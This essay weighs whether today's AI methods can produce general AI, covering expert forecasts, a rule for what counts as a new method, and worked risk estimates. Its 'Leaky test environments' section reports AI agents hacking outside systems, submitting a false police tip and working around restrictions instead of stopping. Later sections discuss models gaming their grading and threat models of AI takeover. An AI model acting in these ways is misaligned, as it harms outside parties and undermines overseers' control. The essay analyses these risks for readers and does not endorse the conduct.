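The estimates of 2035 and about 2050 come from different questions, so they don't show that experts now expect a later date. Kruel's question covered only four technical fields and allowed the AI to be better than people at some things and worse at others. The 2026 question covers nearly every office job and requires performance at the level of the top tenth of each profession. The median of 2035 looks quite reasonable now, since AI is already proving famous conjectures and writing most of the code at leading laboratories.

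The 2026 panel also answered before most of that year's mathematical results came out. Forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This is a reason to treat 2047 and 2050 as very uncertain, though one surprise does not discredit a whole panel.

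People who think today's methods are unsuited to general AI often cite the AAAI figure. It is good evidence that most academic researchers doubted that larger models alone would be enough. But "scaling up current AI approaches" could mean only making models larger, or also continuing to add things like reinforcement learning and software tools. Someone could reasonably answer "unlikely" to the first and "likely" to the second.

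### Are these systems still language models?

The same ambiguity affects how we score many recent predictions. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" That December, Marcus ended his list by predicting that language models would be part of general AI, but that scaling alone would not achieve it. Developers have since made their models much larger and also added reinforcement learning, search through many attempts, code execution and proof checkers. Both men can claim to have been right, especially since de Freitas went on to list better memory and new kinds of data among the things still needed.

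The argument for calling these systems language models is that the network still accounts for most of what they can do. It began as a text predictor, reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights, and its output determines when code is run. Tools alone are not enough, since the proof language Lean has existed since 2013 and has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on its own.

The case against counting these systems as the same method is that many critics were talking about something narrower. LeCun objected to models that only predict the next token, whereas a model trained on rewards has also learned what works. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, which no network can do. Marcus has recommended combining networks with symbolic software for decades, so it would be odd to count the success of such a combination against him. The additions also make a large difference,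 as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed.

Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the prediction. If a system with reinforcement learning and a proof checker proves a major theorem, it is not a counterexample to the prediction that a network trained only to predict text will never do so. It is a counterexample to the claim that the companies building language models are on the wrong track, because those companies added the new parts without starting again. Critics cheat if they make the broad claim and then retreat to the narrow one when a system succeeds, as do supporters who predict that size will be enough and then call every new idea a form of scaling.

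Whether two systems count as using the same method depends on how broadly the method is described. AlphaGo was a neural network that learned from human games, improved through reinforcement learning and searched through possible moves. Much the same outline fits a modern reasoning model. Yet Daniel Filan, one of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety*, considers AlphaGo and language models quite different, and expects AGI to differ from language models about as much as they differ from AlphaGo. He points out that people once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about.

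The interviewer tried to measure such differences by asking how many "transformer-sized breakthroughs" remain before human-level AI. The unit is sensible, but people could still disagree afterwards about whether a given idea was big enough to count. The interviewer also admits to inferring some of the answers from "the vibe of the conversation".

### Naming the change in advance

Both sides could better settle the matter by writing down, before the result is known, which changes would count as a new method. For example, they could count a method as new if it requires developers to train the main network from scratch, with either a different first training task or a different way of adjusting its weights.

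| Change | Must developers start from scratch? | New first task, or new way of adjusting weights? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | No | No | Same method |
| Code execution, search or proof checkers | No | No | Same method |
| Further gradient descent while a released model is in use | No | No | Same method |
| Mixture of experts | Usually | No | Same method |
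| LeCun's models, which predict representations instead of text | Yes | Yes | New method |
| Sutton and Javed's agents, which learn from experience throughout | Yes | Yes | New method |

The rule is stricter than counting every system that uses neural networks and gradient descent, because supporters of today's methods could then take credit even for LeCun's models. It is looser than counting only systems built by next-word prediction alone, which no leading company has relied on for years.

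Marcus could object that the rule counts his own remedy as part of the existing method. He could propose another rule, such as counting a system as a hybrid if its score falls by more than half when testers take away its software tools. Testers could check that too and report a result under each rule, as long as both rules are chosen before anyone knows who would win.

Judging one of LeCun's predictions requires such a rule. He said in January 2025 that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use" today's language models, at least as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later they are still at the centre of the leading systems. Under the rule in the table, he will be right if the leading systems of January 2030 are built around networks that began by learning something other than text prediction. Adding other software around a network that began with text prediction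 will not count.

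## Whether unsuited methods would remove the danger

AI could still be dangerous even if LeCun is right and no system built with today's methods ever becomes general. The danger could come from systems that are not general, or from a general AI that somebody builds in another way.

### Time to prepare

The best argument that unsuited methods would remove the danger is that if general AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, governments and researchers may have decades to work out how to test, secure and regulate it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and is far more worried than he is, partly agrees. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio accepts that today's AI lacks fundamental pieces and says that, if we are lucky, finding them will take decades.

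However, even if today's methods are unsuited to producing general AI, the missing idea could take fifty years to find or turn up next spring. Bengio writes that his concern "does not rest on the assumption that scaling and engineering will suffice", because well-funded groups are already looking for the missing pieces. LeCun leads one of these groups, and anyone who expects his company to find the missing idea soon can't also count on decades of delay.

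LeCun also thinks false alarms do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, and thinks such talk becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate. These are real harms of exaggerating the danger, but they are not evidence of how large the danger is.

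### Leaky test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026) reports that Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. In his view, they should have been in sandboxes, sealed-off environments for running untested software, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". According to 박, he said in Seoul in October that AI development is safer than building jets if it follows proper safety standards.

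Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents partly supports him. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The tests required the models to attack a target, and the mistake was letting them reach real ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an automatic monitor now ends a task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online.

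LeCun's explanation fits other incidents less well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Anthropic asked a small model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder. A leaky sandbox doesn't explain this, because the task itself took the model to real websites.

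In most of the cases in that report, when the model can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The restriction was part of what people wanted, so these agents were not doing exactly what people had asked.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and the police site marked the tip as spam. They are still accidents in the everyday sense, and none of them required general AI. LeCun could reply that better design would have prevented them all. It probably would have, but that doesn't mean developers will prevent the next ones. The Philadelphia police learned about the tip more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. One of the four hacking incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

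### Harm without generality

Bengio argues that an AI does not have to be completely general to do catastrophic harm. He points out that a virus could destroy humanity despite having essentially no intelligence. An AI that was good with language but useless at controlling robots could manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a similar argument without relying on the abilities that skeptics find most far-fetched. It assumes that the AI can't improve itself much, can't invent advanced nanotechnology and is no more persuasive than a skilled con artist. Speed, memory and better planning could still make it dangerous. The system "doesn't have to really be general", because it could be dangerous even if it couldn't write poetry or fold clothes.

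That essay proves less than it seems to about systems short of general AI. It describes a system that can do any mental task a person can, a hundred times faster. That is a general AI by the definition used here, even if it cannot do physical tasks such as folding clothes. A system well short of this would find it much harder to take over. For example, if it could not cope with unfamiliar situations, its opponents could defeat it by creating one. The essay also assumes that somebody gave the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, and it says that models like GPT-3 were most likely safe to scale up.

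AI needs much less ability to cause lesser harms. A model can break into a hospital's computers without being able to drive or remember what it did last month. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of its developer's hacking tasks even after the developer had removed hacking material from its training. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid of people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" one another. They could do that with a fairly limited tool.

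How much people use agents also matters. As a made-up example, suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks, and people give agents a billion tasks a day. That makes 100 serious incidents a day. If developers made agents ten times safer, there would be ten a day, but if people then used them ten times as much, there would be 100 again.

A skeptic could reply that society already lives with car crashes and fraud, and gradually reduces them through rules, insurance and better engineering. This is a reasonable answer for most accidents and crimes. If today's methods are unsuited to producing general AI, a takeover by AI is much less likely, but that does little to reduce these other harms.

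### Using today's systems to find the missing method

Today's AI systems could help researchers find a method that leads to general AI, even if they could never become general themselves. A tool doesn't need to have the ability it helps to create. For example, people used saws and lathes to build the first aeroplanes.

Today's AI systems are well suited to much of AI research. To test a new learning algorithm, a researcher writes the code, trains a small network with it, compares the result with that of the old algorithm, and keeps the better one. This is mostly programming with quick, numerical feedback, which is where today's systems are strongest. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a varied set of specialized tools could automate such research one task at a time, including the work of improving the tools, without a general AI that rewrites itself.

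But if today's methods are unsuited to general AI, the systems they produce may be unable to invent the new concepts this research needs most. No model has clearly shown that it can invent one, and METR's researchers had models design evaluations for them and found none useful. People might still have to supply the main ideas, which would limit how much AI could speed up the search.

Suppose coding and small experiments take 60% of the time in a research project, and having ideas and waiting for large experiments take the other 40%. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, a 100-day project will take 6 + 40 = 46 days. Research then goes about 2.2 times as fast, and a method that would have taken thirty years to find takes about fourteen. Even if the coding and small experiments took no time at all, research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

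AI could speed things up more than this if large numbers of attempts can replace some of the ideas. Agents could test thousands of variations on a learning algorithm unattended. The automatic search that found a new rule for playing Atari games in 2020 shows that this sometimes works. Byrnes's objection still applies, since each candidate may have to train for weeks before anyone can tell whether it is a good general learner, and AI agents can't speed up that training.

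Such a search could also produce general AI by accident, even if today's methods can't produce it directly. A company might ask its agents to find a learning algorithm that cuts its training costs, and get one that can learn a far wider range of things than anyone expected. This could happen without anyone understanding beforehand why the algorithm worked.

### A new method on computers already built

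Bengio worries most that somebody will find a better algorithm and get a major jump in intelligence by running it on existing data and computers. The people in charge of it would have "something like dynamite in their hands".

A new learning algorithm might run immediately in data centres that companies had built for language models, whereas most new technologies spread only as fast as people can build the equipment. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, about ten billion times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. A method discovered in 2030 could therefore start with far more computing power than it would have had in 2018. A longer wait gives people more time to prepare, but also makes a larger jump possible when the method arrives.

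LeCun rejects this possibility. In 박's report from Seoul, he says that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. The history of today's methods partly supports him. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until five years later. Any new method would probably start with immature software and chips designed for something else. Its inventors would also see it succeed on small problems before they tried it on large ones.

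But the transformer's delay was partly because researchers had to wait for bigger computers, which they might not have to do for a later method. Gradual progress can also be fast. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard software rose from 0.4% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. That rise came over several models rather than in a single jump, but few governments could draft and pass a law in eight months.

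### General ability from many services

In Drexler's model of AI services, general ability might not require a general AI system. A service is a product that does a particular kind of task. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and still be safe. Some services would develop other services, and Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities.

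Suppose a hospital buys a new type of scanner, and no existing AI can interpret its images. One service collects images with known diagnoses, another trains a network on them, a third tests the network on new patients, and a fourth monitors it for mistakes once doctors start using it. None of these services can do much by itself, but together they have acquired a new skill. The next week, they could learn a task for an insurance company in the same way.

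Whether a collection of AI services would disprove the claim that today's methods can't produce general AI depends on what counts as one system. If the whole collection counts, and today's methods can build every service in it, then the claim is false. The claim could be true if only a single network counts, but the collection could still do most of the work a general AI would do and create many of the same dangers.

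Someone who thinks that even the whole collection would fall short should be able to name the tasks it would fail at. Tasks with few examples and slow results seem the most likely. For instance, a service learning to advise a newly independent country would have little training data, and it might take years to see whether its advice was good.

Drexler finds the model fairly reassuring because people would set the goals, services could check one another, and general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value". If somebody built a dangerous agent anyway, very capable services would probably already exist, and some of them could help with defence. But he also thinks the services would bring "ample risks". They could help people with bad intentions, make addictive products more effective, and make dangerous general agents easier to build. He says the conditions for preventing a collection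 of services from behaving like an agent need further study.

Developers have not followed this plan closely since 2019. They sell general models that act as agents, and customers evidently see some value in one system that can do many jobs. These agents also use specialized software, so they combine parts of both designs. Drexler's reassurances about narrow services therefore apply only partly to the systems people use now.

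### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, disagrees with LeCun about as much as an expert can. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that even a US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. If development continues at full speed, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". One of his worries, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

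In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, also gave estimates for the next year. He put the risk of a takeover at about 10%, but thinks it is significantly higher without precautions that slow developers down. If they do not slow down, he put the chance of superintelligence at "maybe a 1/3". If a takeover requires superintelligence, the last two estimates imply that the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is more than 30%.

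Christiano and LeCun disagree about both what today's methods can do and how hard the resulting systems would be to control. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). LeCun treats mathematics as an exception. If today's methods are unsuited to producing general AI, Christiano's estimate of takeover risk for the next year should be much lower, because somebody would have to find a new method and scale it up within months. But his concern about control would apply to a general AI built by any method.

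His main proposal also makes sense whether or not today's methods are suited to general AI. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Algorithms are far easier to copy than data centres, and anyone with a data centre could use a stolen algorithm. If today's methods are missing something essential, the algorithm that supplies it would be especially worth stealing. Christiano admits that few people share his view, and LeCun opposes slowing development.

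### How much the danger would fall

A rough calculation shows how much the unsuitability claim could matter. The chance of general AI within, say, twenty years has two parts:

P(general AI) = P(current methods produce it) + P(other methods produce it)

The second part includes only the cases in which current methods fail, so that nothing is counted twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that current methods have a 40% chance of producing general AI, and that other methods have a 20% chance if current methods fail. Current methods fail in 60% of cases, so other methods add 12 percentage points, for a total of 52%.

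If the unsuitability claim is true, the first part drops to zero. The second rises from 12% to 20%, because other methods now count in every case. The total is therefore 20%, much lower than 52% but far from negligible.

AI-assisted research then raises the second part. If research goes 2.2 times as fast, as in the earlier example, twenty years of work equals 44 years at the old pace. If each of those years has the same chance of success, the chance of failure is 0.8²·² = 61%, so the chance of success is 39%.

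| How much AI speeds up the search for other methods | Chance of general AI if current methods can't produce it | Chance of general AI if current methods have a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 52% |
| 2.2 times | 39% | 63% |
| 3 times | 49% | 69% |
| 5 times | 67% | 80% |

In every row, general AI is less likely if current methods are unsuited to it. But the difference shrinks from 32 percentage points to 13 as AI speeds up the search for alternatives.

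To turn such a chance into a risk of catastrophe, Bengio suggests multiplying the chance that people learn to build a superhuman AI by the chance that somebody gives it a catastrophic goal or makes it dangerously misaligned, and then by the chance that our defences fail. For general AI, suppose the chance of a catastrophic goal is 10%, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 20%, and the chance that defences fail is 25%. The chance of at least one of the first two is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and multiplying by 25% gives a 7% risk of catastrophe if general AI is built.

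If research goes 2.2 times as fast, the risk of catastrophe is 4.4% if current methods have a 40% chance of producing general AI, and 2.7% if they can't produce it. In that second case, the risk falls to 1.1% if people use the extra time to make defences work 90% of the time. If they instead decide there is little to fear and neglect defences until they work only half the time, the risk rises to 5.4%, which is higher than the 4.4% risk when current methods might work and people keep preparing.
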